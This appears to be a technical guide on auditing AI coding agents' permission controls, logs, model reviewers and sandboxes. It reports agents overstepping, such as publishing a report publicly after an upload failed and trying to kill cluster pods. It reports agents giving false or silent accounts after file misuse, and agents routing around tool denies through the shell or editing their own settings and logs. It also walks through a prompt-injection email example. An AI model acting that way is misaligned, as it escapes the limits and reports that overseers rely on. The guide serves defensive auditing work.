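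The list starts to go out of date immediately, because a saved approval, a product update or a new tool on a server can enlarge U. Claude Code can run a hook whenever it detects a change to a settings file, so the auditor can use one to log new rules. Anthropic notes that this hook doesn't run for managed settings that arrive from its servers or from device-management software. It also wouldn't detect a change to a cloud role or a token's scopes, so the auditor has to get those changes from the services that manage them.

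## Measuring approvals from logs and tests

An auditor who has an inventory of what an agent may do without asking still needs logs to see what it did. With good logs, the auditor can count the actions that ran without a person's decision and pick out the serious ones. But a month of harmless actions doesn't show how the controls would handle a dangerous one, so the auditor also has to plant some test actions.

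### What each record needs

A useful record of a tool call has seven fields. The table gives their values for the fictional team, whose Python rule let an agent deploy the shop despite a ban.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | `python scripts/release.py` | A test run and a release look the same |
| Resolved target | The shop's production service | Only the script's name is known, not what it changed |
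| Decision | Allow | Refused calls look like calls that ran |
| Decider | A grant | Automatic approvals may count as a person's |
| Rule used | `Bash(python *)`, shared project file | Nobody knows which rule to correct |
| Settings version | Commit of the settings file, and the Claude Code version | Nobody can reproduce the decision later |
| Result | Script succeeded, and the live version changed | An attempt looks like a completed deployment |

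The action and its target need separate fields because bypasses arise where the two differ. The result should come from the harness, the operating system or the service the agent called, because the agent's own account is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of file misuse and found that, where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Those percentages apply to incidents and demonstrated attacks, not to ordinary sessions.

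The harness should log each permission decision before the action runs and the result afterwards, with a shared identifier. Claude Code does this. Anthropic's *Monitoring* gives one reason to compare the two records. A permission decision can change a call's arguments, so the command that ran may differ from the one the agent proposed.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI record

All three products can export records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for logs and measurements, but the export is off by default. The table is based on Anthropic's page as of September 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* as of May 26 and Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* as of August 21.

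| Field | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Tool name; commands and arguments only if turned on | Tool events; arguments not mentioned | Tool name and arguments |
| Resolved target | Only the path or address in the call | Not mentioned | Only what the arguments contain |
| Decision | Accept or reject | Approved or denied | Accept, reject, automatic accept or modify |
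| Decider | Configuration, a hook or the user | Configuration or the user | Automatic or not |
| Rule used | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Settings version | Program version and changes of mode | Program version, sandbox and approval settings | Approval mode on every record; some settings at startup |
| Result | Success, duration and type of error | Success, duration and a snippet of output | Success, duration and error |

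OpenAI calls its list of Codex events representative, so an auditor should check a real record before concluding that a field is missing. Gemini CLI stopped serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, but Standard and Enterprise subscribers can still use it.

The most damaging omission from the logs is the rule behind each decision. Claude Code labels a decision `config` if it came from a settings file, a company policy, the permission mode, an earlier approval for the session or the tool's built-in status as safe, and Anthropic confirms that the record doesn't show which. No label is specific to the model reviewer either. The auditor can sometimes work out from mode-change events whether the reviewer was active, but a session that stays in one mode produces none. Anthropic lists the same labels for Claude Cowork, its agent for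 general office work.

Labels that mention the user can also be misleading. In an interactive terminal session, `user_permanent` means that someone has just chosen not to be asked again, and later calls under the saved rule get the label `config`. In `claude -p` runs and Agent SDK sessions, those later calls also get `user_permanent`, so an auditor who counts every `user_permanent` label as a human decision could include approvals made when nobody was present.

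Codex has a clearer label for its reviewer, at least in its source code. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) describes a change dated March 19, 2026, that marks approvals by the model reviewer as `automated_reviewer`. Two months later, OpenAI's page still listed only configuration and the user as approval sources. Checking the log of one reviewed call would show which label the installed version uses.

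Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did, while 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access. More worried developers were no more likely to use safeguards. The share of agents whose actions are logged may be higher than 20%, because an administrator can export records from a developer's machine without the developer knowing. But an audit also requires someone to examine the logs, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code only emits the events and leaves alerts and analysis to other software.

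Some companies treat these records as a condition for using agents widely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes a manager at Garner Health who says that letting employees build their own workflows without telemetry "would be very dangerous".

### Four measures and an invented month

Suppose the invented team's agents make 20,000 tool calls in a month, not counting calls that deny rules refused. Grants allow 17,000 of them. Some developers have started using auto mode, so a model reviewer receives 2,000 of the calls, approving 1,975 and blocking 25. People answer prompts for the other 1,000, approving 970 and refusing 30.

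The **automatic approval share** is the fraction of calls that run without a person deciding. Here it is

(17,000 + 1,975) / 20,000 ≈ 94.9%

The share of calls approved automatically is mainly useful for noticing change. If it jumps from 80% to 95% in a week, someone has probably added a broad rule or switched modes. A high share isn't a fault in itself, since most of these calls may format code or read project files.

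The **count of high-consequence actions nobody was asked about** is the number of automatically approved actions whose effects rank near the top of the inventory. Suppose the log contains 120 emails sent, 68 reads of stored credentials and 12 deployments, 200 in total. The emails and deployments broke the team's policy whether or not they did any damage. I would report a count instead of a rate, because a rate falls when the agent reads more harmless files, even if it sends just as many emails.

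The count is also a minimum. Another 1,800 automatic approvals were for Python scripts, and the log doesn't record what those scripts did.

An **unused grant** is one that allowed no call during the period. Claude Code doesn't log which rule allowed a call, so the auditor has to compare each logged command with the rules. If two rules match the same command, it is still allowed after one is deleted, so it helps to list rules that matched no calls separately from rules that matched only calls another rule would have allowed. A rule for a yearly task will also look unused for eleven months, which is partly why the inventory records an owner and a reason for each rule.

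The **refusal rate by decider** is the number of calls a decider refused divided by the number it decided. The model reviewer refused 25 of 2,000 calls (1.25%), and people refused 30 of 1,000 (3%). People aren't necessarily stricter, because they and the reviewer received different calls. Tracking one decider's rate over time on the same kind of call is more informative.

Even then, a software update can change the rate. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code labelled a decision `user_reject` when the permission prompt failed to reach the user. It now labels such decisions `config`. After that update, a team whose prompts often failed would see its users' refusal rate fall even if nobody answered differently.

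With its beta tracing feature turned on, Claude Code can also record how long each call waited for permission. A median wait of one second on prompts with long scripts would suggest that people aren't reading the scripts. Long waits are harder to interpret, because the person may have been away from the computer.

### What a clean sample leaves open

The auditor can't read all 18,975 automatic approvals, so suppose they draw 300 at random and find no harm. If *q* is the true share of harmful approvals, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

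*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So up to about 1% of the 18,975 automatic approvals, or about 190 actions, could be harmful, and a clean sample would still be reasonably likely. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful action they read. If they recognize only half, the bound roughly doubles, to about 380 actions. An auditor could easily miss half, because the record of a command, like an approval prompt, may not show what the command does.

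A published miss rate gives a different view of the same month. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 calls sent to the model reviewer were dangerous and that it misses 17% of them, the rate Anthropic measured on 52 real overeager actions. The expected number of misses is

20 × 0.17 = 3.4

Since that rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, the expected number of missed calls ranges from about two to six. The 20 is an assumption, but the auditor can estimate the actual total from the calls the reviewer blocked. If the auditor reads all 25 blocked calls and judges 17 of them dangerous, those 17 are the 83% that the reviewer caught. The total would then be 17 / 0.83 ≈ 20.5, with about 3.5 missed. This estimate works only if the published miss rate applies to the team's own work, which planted tests can help establish.

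### Sampling by consequence

The random sample would contain none of those misses in about 19 months out of 20. It covers 300 of the 18,975 automatic approvals, or 1.6%, so on average it would contain 0.05 of the 3.4 misses. Yet one of those misses, such as a deployment or a leaked token, could matter more than everything else in the log.

The auditor can use the same 300 readings differently, by taking all the high-consequence actions and sampling the others more lightly:

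| Group | Automatic approvals | Expected in a random sample | Read under a weighted plan | Upper bound if the weighted plan finds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High consequence | 200 | 3 | 200 | None left unread |
| Scripts with unknown effects | 1,800 | 28 | 75 | About 70 |
| Routine edits, reads and formatting | 16,975 | 268 | 25 | About 1,900 |

The auditor has accepted a far worse bound for routine actions in order to read every email, deployment and credential access. The team can undo most routine actions, and few affect anything outside the project. If the inventory ranks the right effects and the log identifies them, the auditor will read the record of any miss in the first group.

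Misses may also be hidden in the scripts. The weighted plan raises the chance of reading any particular script only from 1.6% to 4.2%. Recording which files and services the scripts touched would help more than reading more records, because the auditor could then move the serious scripts into the first group.

The weighted sample can't be treated as a plain percentage, because it contains far more serious actions than an ordinary day's work does. To estimate the total number of harmful approvals, the auditor has to scale up each group separately:

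estimated total = Σ *N* × *k* / *n*

where *N* is the size of the group, *n* the number read and *k* the number found harmful. One harmful script among the 75 would stand for about 24 among the 1,800. The auditor still has to choose the records within each group at random, or they will tend to pick the ones that are easy to understand.

### Replaying calls against a stricter policy

The team can also use a log to check what a new rule would do before adopting it. In a replay, the auditor computes the decision the proposed policy would give each recorded call, without executing anything. Calls that change from "allow" to "ask" or "deny" would now need approval or be blocked. This is a drawback of the new policy, but some of those calls may be the reason for adopting it.

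Suppose the team wants to replace `Bash(python *)` with rules for three scripts that the agent can't edit. The old rule allowed 1,600 of the month's 1,800 script calls. In the replay, 1,300 of those calls match the new rules and 300 would need a prompt. For eight developers and 20 working days, that is about two extra prompts per developer per day. The auditor can also check the 300 calls for anything the team would have wanted to refuse.

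For Codex, the auditor can compute these decisions with the product's own rule-checking command. For a product without one, the auditor can write a small program that applies the documented order of precedence. The program may contain mistakes, so the auditor can first run it with the old policy and check that it reproduces the logged decisions.

A replay needs the context of each call, including the mode, the folder and the rules in force, so it depends on the settings version in the record. It also can't predict the rest of a session once the new policy blocks a call that originally ran, because the agent might have asked the user, given up or tried something else. The estimate of 300 prompts could therefore be too high or too low.

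Replaying calls through a model reviewer is harder. The reviewer needs the conversation as well as the command, and its decision may change between runs, so the auditor should submit each call several times and report how often the reviewer approves it. A replay that uses the same parser as the harness can reveal over-broad grants, but it won't find commands that the harness misreads, because it will repeat the parser's errors.

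### Planting actions with known answers

To find bypasses and measure a miss rate, the auditor needs test actions whose correct outcome is known beforehand. The auditor should run them in an isolated copy of the team's setup, with the same settings and product version but with dummy credentials, a mail server that delivers nothing, and a deployment service that only records requests. The actions should be harmless even if every control fails.

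For the invented team, a first set might look like this:

| Planted action | Correct outcome | What another outcome would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Format the source code | Allow | A false block or an unnecessary prompt |
| Deploy through a Python script | Refuse | A grant broader than its owner meant |
| Edit a link that leads outside the project | Ask, naming the real destination | A bypass through a misleading prompt |
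| Email a dummy customer file to a test address | Ask | A connector rule that covers too much |
| Overwrite a shared branch after a vague request to tidy up | Block by the model reviewer | A misjudged approval |

The auditor should try several routes to each protected effect and check the dummy services as well as the log. If the deployment service received a request but the log contains no decision to allow it, either the harness missed the action or the record is missing.

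Zhong and colleagues used a similar design to test their experimental filesystem on 11 tasks, each with a hidden destructive side effect. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, so an auditor who relied on the agent to report problems would have missed the damage.

If the auditor types an order to overwrite the branch, the model reviewer may correctly treat it as the user's consent. A test of overreach therefore needs a vague or limited request that leaves the agent to propose the dangerous action. If the agent never proposes it, the test provides evidence about the model but doesn't test the controls, and the auditor may need to send the call directly to the harness.

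The number of tests needed depends on what makes the decision. A written rule gives the same answer each time, so one test for each form of a command and each product version is usually enough. A model reviewer's answers can vary, and a small set of tests leaves wide uncertainty. If the reviewer blocks all of 29 different dangerous actions, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is about 10%, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Each dangerous action should have a similar-looking harmless counterpart, so the tests also measure the false-block rate.

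The team can also test people by occasionally planting a dangerous prompt in the isolated copy, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Developers should agree to this beforehand without knowing when it will happen. Because they know a test is coming, they may be more careful than usual, so the measured miss rate is probably lower than the true rate.

### Reviewing sequences as well as calls

All these methods can miss a leak if they examine one call at a time, because several calls that are each acceptable can produce a leak together. If the team's agent copies a customer's order history into a summary file and then emails the file to an outside address, the record of the email looks routine to an auditor who hasn't read the earlier records.

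A logged refusal can also make a control look successful when the next record shows that it failed. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, harm or a weakness arose because policies on built-in tools didn't cover the shell. When a harness refused to let an agent read or delete a file with a built-in tool, the agent could do the same thing with a shell command.

Several attempts also give a model reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous calls and an agent tries three different ways to reach the same effect, the chance that at least one gets through is

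1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

This assumes the attempts are independent. The figure would be lower if a reviewer that detected the danger once detects it again, and higher if the agent finds a less conspicuous route.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to complete, through a sequence of actions, something an earlier refusal was meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI described restoring limited access to a model built for long-running tasks, with monitoring of its sequences of actions. This condition is sensible because a reviewer who sees only the latest call can't tell whether it completes such a sequence.

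For the invented team, the auditor could start by reading what followed each of the 55 refusals by people and the model reviewer, looking for a later call with the same target. They could then trace each outgoing message back to the files and pages the agent had read before sending it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both attach an identifier to the calls that follow from one user request, which makes these sequences easier to assemble. But an agent may read a secret during one request and send it during the next, so the auditor sometimes needs the whole session.

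Subagents complicate this because their calls can run alongside the main agent's. Claude Code's traces record which agent started which subagent. Anthropic recommends sorting a session's events by time and using the event number only to break ties, because the numbering restarts when a new process resumes the session.

### Missing records

The 20,000 calls in the invented month include only those that reached the log. The nightly job runs on a build server without the team's managed settings, so it would export nothing unless someone had turned on telemetry there separately. If the job connects to the model with an API key, its events include no account name, only a random installation ID and a session ID. Anthropic's solution is to add a label to the job's records that identifies it.

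Records can also disappear after the harness creates them. Codex sends events in batches and sends the rest at shutdown, so a crash could lose the last few. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, which may be too soon for a quarterly audit. It can log each cleanup, including how many transcripts it deleted.

The best way to check the log is to compare it with a record that the harness doesn't produce. If the mail server received 130 messages through the agent's connector and the harness logged 120, at least ten messages, or about 8%, are missing from the log. A script that used the connector's credential may have sent them without a separate tool call. This comparison works only if the agent has its own credential, because otherwise the mail server can't distinguish the agent's messages from the developer's.

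A smaller check is to match decisions with results. In Claude Code, an approved call should produce a result, and a refused call never does. An approval without a result may mean that the user interrupted the call, the process crashed or the record was lost. The auditor should also run one harmless test call in each place the team uses agents, such as the terminal, the desktop app and the nightly job, and check that each call appears in the log.

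### Logs the agent can alter

A transcript on a developer's laptop is weak evidence of what an agent did, because an agent that can run any Python script as that developer can usually edit or delete the transcript. Google's example for local logging, which writes Gemini CLI's records to `.gemini/telemetry.log`, is convenient for debugging but has the same weakness.

It is safer to send each event promptly to a separate server that accepts new records but doesn't let the developer's account change old ones. Gusto, another of the companies Vorwerck describes, routes its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy. Such a proxy could keep its own record of calls to connected services, and the agent couldn't change that record from the laptop.

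The agent also mustn't be able to redirect or turn off the export. Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code removes a developer's destination settings if they conflict with one the administrator set. But a developer can still turn off a type of record unless the administrator sets that option too. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file, so a downloaded repository can't change them, but it accepts them from the user's own configuration file. An agent with unrestricted access to the user's files could change those settings for later sessions.

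Even a remote log may contain false entries. If the server's access token is in a file the agent can read, a script could submit invented records, though it couldn't remove real ones. Comparing the log with the services' own records would expose an invented email or deployment.

### Private data in logs

Detailed logs are more useful, but they can be dangerous to keep because a command may contain an access token or a customer's name. Claude Code leaves out commands and arguments by default, but if someone turns them on, it exports each shell command in full. Gemini CLI includes the text of users' prompts by default once telemetry is on. Codex leaves prompts out by default, but its result event includes a snippet of output that could contain whatever the command printed.

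The export has to include some sensitive data, because the auditor needs the command to identify its effect and the user's request to judge whether the agent overstepped. The team could export commands for all calls but include prompts only for sessions with a refusal or a high-consequence action. For other sessions, prompt lengths and the identifiers that link the calls are enough.

Anthropic advises customers to filter sensitive values in the system that receives the events. By then the values have left the developer's machine, so it is better to keep secrets out of commands. The team can also replace each secret with a keyed hash, a code computed from the secret and a key that the auditor doesn't hold. The same secret always gives the same code, so the auditor can follow it from a file to an email without being able to read it. An ordinary hash protects short or predictable values less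 well, because someone can guess the value and check whether the code matches.

Logs of agent activity also record people's work. Claude Code's events include the developer's email address when it is available, and tracing adds how long the agent waited for an answer to each permission prompt. If managers used those times to judge productivity, developers would have a reason to rush their answers, which is the habit the audit is meant to detect.

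## Correcting the findings and repeating the audit

Suppose the tests confirm that the invented team's agent can deploy the shop through a Python script. The team could narrow the rule that allows Python or remove the deploy permission from the developers' credentials. Removing the permission stops the deployment even if the harness misreads a command, but the agent can still use Python to read private files. Narrowing the rule protects the files too, but only as long as the harness applies the rule correctly, so serious findings often need both corrections.

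### Narrowing, ending or removing a grant

When a grant permits more than its owner meant, the team should start from what the owner wanted. If nobody remembers, the team can delete the grant and see who complains. For the six entries in the invented team's inventory, the corrections might look like this:

| Entry | Correction | Test in the isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(black src)` | Install the formatter outside the project folder | The agent can't change the formatter without a prompt |
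| Allow `Bash(python *)` | Allow three named scripts, stored where the agent can't edit them | Any other Python script prompts |
| `acceptEdits` by default | Keep it, now that the scripts and formatter are elsewhere | Ordinary edits still run without a prompt |
| Allow every mail tool | Allow only searching and reading, with a read-only token | The test mail server rejects a message sent by a script |
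| Deny the deployment command | Keep the rule, and remove deployment rights from the credential | Deployment fails even with the rule turned off |
| Nightly job in bypass mode | Run it in a container with a narrow list of allowed tools and no deployment credential | The dummy deployment service receives no request |

The tests matter because editing a settings file may not fix the problem. Another file may still contain the old rule, or the agent may be able to do the same thing another way. The read-only mail token creates extra work because it stops agents from sending mail even when a person agrees, which the policy allows. A developer would now have to send the mail, or the team would need a separate sending tool that always asks for approval.

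Some grants that are reasonable for a week become unreasonable if they last a year. Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that "always allow" choices and session-wide permissions steadily widen what agents may do, with no systematic way to narrow those permissions. Writing an expiry date in a register doesn't end a grant, so the team should tie the grant to something that expires automatically, such as a temporary cloud role or a short-lived token. The scientific gateway that Thareja and colleagues describe issues each user a new scheduler token at the start of every session, so nobody has to remember to renew it.

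In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork couldn't revoke an agent's access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. An auditor who checks only a new session would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost access.

### Refusing the worst actions whatever the user says

If people misjudge approvals, they need fewer prompts and clearer descriptions of what each action will do. Replacing the team's Python rule would add about 300 prompts a month. If each took 33 seconds, the median for the clearest prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the eight developers would spend a total of about 2.8 hours a month on them, or 21 minutes each. That seems acceptable. If the team had to add 3,000 prompts a month, it would do better to redesign the task or confine the agent more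 tightly.

Better approval prompts still leave the decision to someone who may be tired, so the team can block a few actions without asking anyone. The best actions to block are those that do permanent or widespread harm and have few legitimate uses, such as publishing credentials or deleting a production database. The invented team can block all deployments by agents because its policy already forbids them, but it would have to change its policy to block mail the same way.

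Claude Code's hard denies apply this idea to the model reviewer, and organizations can add their own. Hard denies address misses caused by vague consent, but they still depend on a model's judgement, so they don't help when the reviewer fails to recognize the action.

A deny rule in the settings doesn't depend on a model, but it matches only the forms of a command its author anticipated. Removing the credential is more dependable than either, because the service refuses the request however the agent phrases it. For the worst actions, the team should use all three if it can, and test each with the others turned off.

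### Keeping one failed check from being enough

To fix the cause of a bypass, the harness has to check an action's actual effect as late as possible, as Claude Code does when it opens an approved file. For a message, the harness can check the recipient after filling in every variable. If the harness can't determine the effect beforehand, as with most scripts, it should treat the effect as unknown and run the script under tight limits.

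The agent also mustn't be able to change the check. It is safest for an administrator's account to own the policy files and for the agent to run under an account that can't write to them. A rule that blocks the agent's editing tool from changing the settings gives less protection, because a script can edit the same files. The same applies to hooks, to scripts that other rules approve, and to the variables that specify the location of the harness's settings.

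A sandbox can contain an action that the harness wrongly allowed. Suppose the harness wrongly allows one dangerous command in a hundred and the sandbox fails to contain one in fifty. If the failures are independent, both happen for one dangerous command in 5,000. But if the same settings file controls both and the agent can edit it, one edit can disable both. The sandbox also gives no protection if it fails to start and the harness runs the command anyway.

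The auditor can test this by setting the isolated copy to approve everything and then attempting each protected effect. If an attempt still fails, a second layer of protection is blocking it. If the dummy deployment service receives a request, the team was relying on the approval check alone to prevent deployments.

### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox that lets an agent use a service usually can't check what the agent does with it. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The model reviewer blocked the attempt. Developers often need sites like that to download code, and a sandbox that permits the address will normally permit uploads too.

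In a second case, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of containers on a computing cluster, during a long session. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The model reviewer flagged these commands before they ran. A sandbox on the developer's machine would have let them through if the agent had legitimate access to the cluster, because the damage would have happened on the cluster, not on that machine.

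The service, or something between it and the agent, has to enforce the limits on such actions. The team can give the agent its own account, which can cancel only the jobs that account started. A mail server can let the account send only to addresses inside the company, and a cluster can require a second person's agreement before anyone deletes more than a few jobs at once. Limiting the number of actions does little to prevent leaks, however, because one message can contain everything an attacker wants.

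### Rules enforced by ordinary code

Deterministic software can also check each call to a service against written rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, states conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can continue with the user's task.

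Writing rules for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The difficulty is that the agent may learn something false from an attacker. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

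A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, checks across all possible arguments whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
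2. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model proposes allowing the agent to read mail, look up the Slack account and post a message. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
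4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Even if the hidden instruction had fooled the model that drafts the rules, adding permission to send email would have expanded the agent's permissions, which can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It limits the agent only to what someone has already approved. Between steps 2 and 3, the agent could have posted to anyone on Slack, and a false Slack name would have led to a policy that allowed messages only to the wrong person. Progent would have accepted that policy automatically because it was narrower than the previous one.

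Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in everyday tasks such as banking and email. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user. The results therefore show how well GPT-4o drafted the rules, not how much the approval requirement adds.

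With the initial rules and no updates, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. But that result depends on the reviewer catching every inappropriate rule, and the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect that from a busy user.

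*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for depending on correct and complete hand-written policies, and warns that hostile tool results could loosen its rules during an update. Requiring approval to expand the rules addresses that risk if the approver is careful. The criticism of hand-written policies applies less to rules that a model drafts, but a model can also omit a restriction. Wang and colleagues cite a test of another system, AgentSpec, in which model-written rules covered only 71% of the necessary constraints.

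Progent has other limits that an audit should record. It can't stop harm that uses only the calls a task needs, such as an attacker persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product. It also doesn't check the agent's text output. Users can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent, but then it doesn't cover tools built into the agent, which for a coding agent may include the shell and the file editor.

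The set A(*P*) also contains calls rather than their effects. A rule that limits the recipient of a Slack message works well because the recipient is a separate argument with a clear meaning. A shell command is a single piece of text, so a rule about it handles scripts and variables as poorly as an ordinary allowlist does. Progent would therefore suit the team's mail connector better than its Python scripts.

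### Effort, formal rules and predictable enforcement

Progent is one of 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed in the first half of 2026. They looked for three qualities. A system should demand little effort from users, state its policies in a formal way, and enforce them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer. Each quality was common, but no proposal fully achieved all three:

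| Quality | Proposals out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Low effort for users | 12 |
| Formal specification | 11 |
| Deterministic enforcement | 12 |
| All three | 0 |

Of the 12 proposals that reduced users' effort, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal specifications. In the review, Progent is listed as having formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but not as a low-effort system. Having a model draft the rules should reduce effort, though the user still has to judge the expansions. None of the 21 proposals came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

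Formal rules take effort to write because someone has to say exactly what they want. It is easier to write "don't share anything private", but then a model has to decide what counts as private. AC4A and Prudentia are the two proposals that came closest to combining low effort with formal rules. AC4A accepts natural language but doesn't fully define its formal rules, while Prudentia has formal rules but frequently asks the user to decide.

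The five commercial agents in the review mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and a model reviewer that users couldn't easily inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve actions in advance. Codex let users turn its model reviewer on and off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking under a setting called "Needs approval", and the browser's record of the call showed that no approval was required. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not get one. Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the companies have released new versions since. The finding still gives auditors a reason to test an "ask" setting before relying on it.

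### What strict limits cost

Strict limits block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues describe Codex's network-isolated container as safe but obstructive, and Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, as convenient but prone to incidents. Blocking whole tools is especially crude. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removed every tool that seemed unnecessary for a task. Agents using that defence completed fewer legitimate tasks than those using Progent. It also stopped fewer attacks, because the remaining tools accepted any arguments.

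The benefits of interrupting people less are harder to measure. Anthropic reports that, within Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it produced about 25% more pull requests. Those people may already have been heavier users, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work. But a manager who believes even part of the increase is real will resist a correction that brings back constant prompts.

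Users may also turn the protection off. Engineers at Gusto were starting to bypass permission checks entirely because of repeated prompts, so the company adopted auto mode. An administrator can disable bypass mode, but a frustrated developer can install a different agent or copy the work to a personal machine. The official logs would then show fewer dangerous actions even though the risk had grown.

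After each correction, the auditor should check how many sessions use bypass mode, how many requests the harness refuses, and whether agents have appeared that aren't in the inventory. The team also needs a quick way to request a temporary exception, because if arranging one takes two days, many people will use bypass mode, which takes two seconds.

### When to repeat the audit

An annual audit would miss most of what changes. Anthropic lists Claude Code 2.1.205 as the latest version on July 17, 2026, and by late November its documentation covered 2.1.311. If every number was a release, Anthropic released about six versions a week. A team can't repeat a full audit that often, but it can pin the version it uses, run a short set of automatic tests before each upgrade, and check more when something important changes.

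| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or connector, or a changed description | The effects and credentials within reach | Its inventory entry, and trial calls on a dummy account |
| New model for the agent | Which actions it proposes | Vague requests with obstacles and tempting shortcuts |
| New model or rules for the reviewer | The miss rate and false-block rate | All planted actions, including the harmless ones |
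| New harness version | Command parsing, defaults and log labels | One test per rule, known bypass routes, and a check of the logs |
| Changed setting, role or token scope | Effective permissions | The derivation of effects, and a replay of recent calls |
| Incident or published flaw | Confidence in the control that failed | The failed case and its variants, on every agent with that control |
| Three months without a full audit | Saved approvals and expired reasons | The whole inventory, and a new sample of the logs |

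The three-month limit is a suggestion, and a team whose agents can move money may want a shorter one. An incident should trigger a new audit even if it caused no harm. After a blocked deployment, for example, the agent may try again by a route that nobody has blocked.

Each repeat audit should include the tests that passed last time. After Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's reviewer, the reviewer began to miss attacks it had caught before, and retesting only the earlier failures wouldn't have revealed this. The tester should also withhold some cases from the people who write the correction, as Apollo Research did, so that they can't tune the correction to the test.

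Small improvements in a model reviewer's score can be due to chance. Suppose the reviewer missed five of 29 dangerous actions before a correction and two of 29 different ones afterwards. If the correction had no effect, the later set would still contain two or fewer of the seven misses about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test, one-sided). The team would need more cases before claiming that the reviewer has improved.

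Someone other than the agent's operator should sign off on the result. The operator has to answer the extra prompts and may have written the faulty rule, so they have reasons to accept a weak correction. In the invented team, the person responsible for the production service would be a better reviewer. They should see each failed test pass when rerun, and any risk the team accepts should have a named owner and a review date. The operator can still explain the findings and propose corrections.

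### Binding duties and advice

Most of these recommendations are voluntary. The main binding rules considered here are in the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is classed as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or acting as a safety component in certain products. An agent that maintains a shop's code would not normally qualify, while one that ranks applicants probably would, even if both used the same model and harness.

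The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations that create a risk and monitor how the system operates. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list specific fields, so it doesn't expressly require a record of which rule approved each action, although an auditor would want one.

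As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override or stop the system, and to remain aware that they may rely on it too readily. An approval prompt that people accept by habit would be weak evidence of effective oversight, although the article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

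Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists their duties, which include:

- giving responsibility for oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitoring the system according to its instructions for use;
- keeping automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
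- suspending use and informing the provider and authorities if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk;
- telling affected workers before using the system in the workplace.

A model reviewer can't fill the oversight role, because Article 26 requires natural persons. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon wherever those transcripts are among the logs the article covers. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, recommends documenting oversight by recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what makes them intervene and whom they contact next, rather than relying on an organizational chart. This is advice on how to show compliance, not part of the law.

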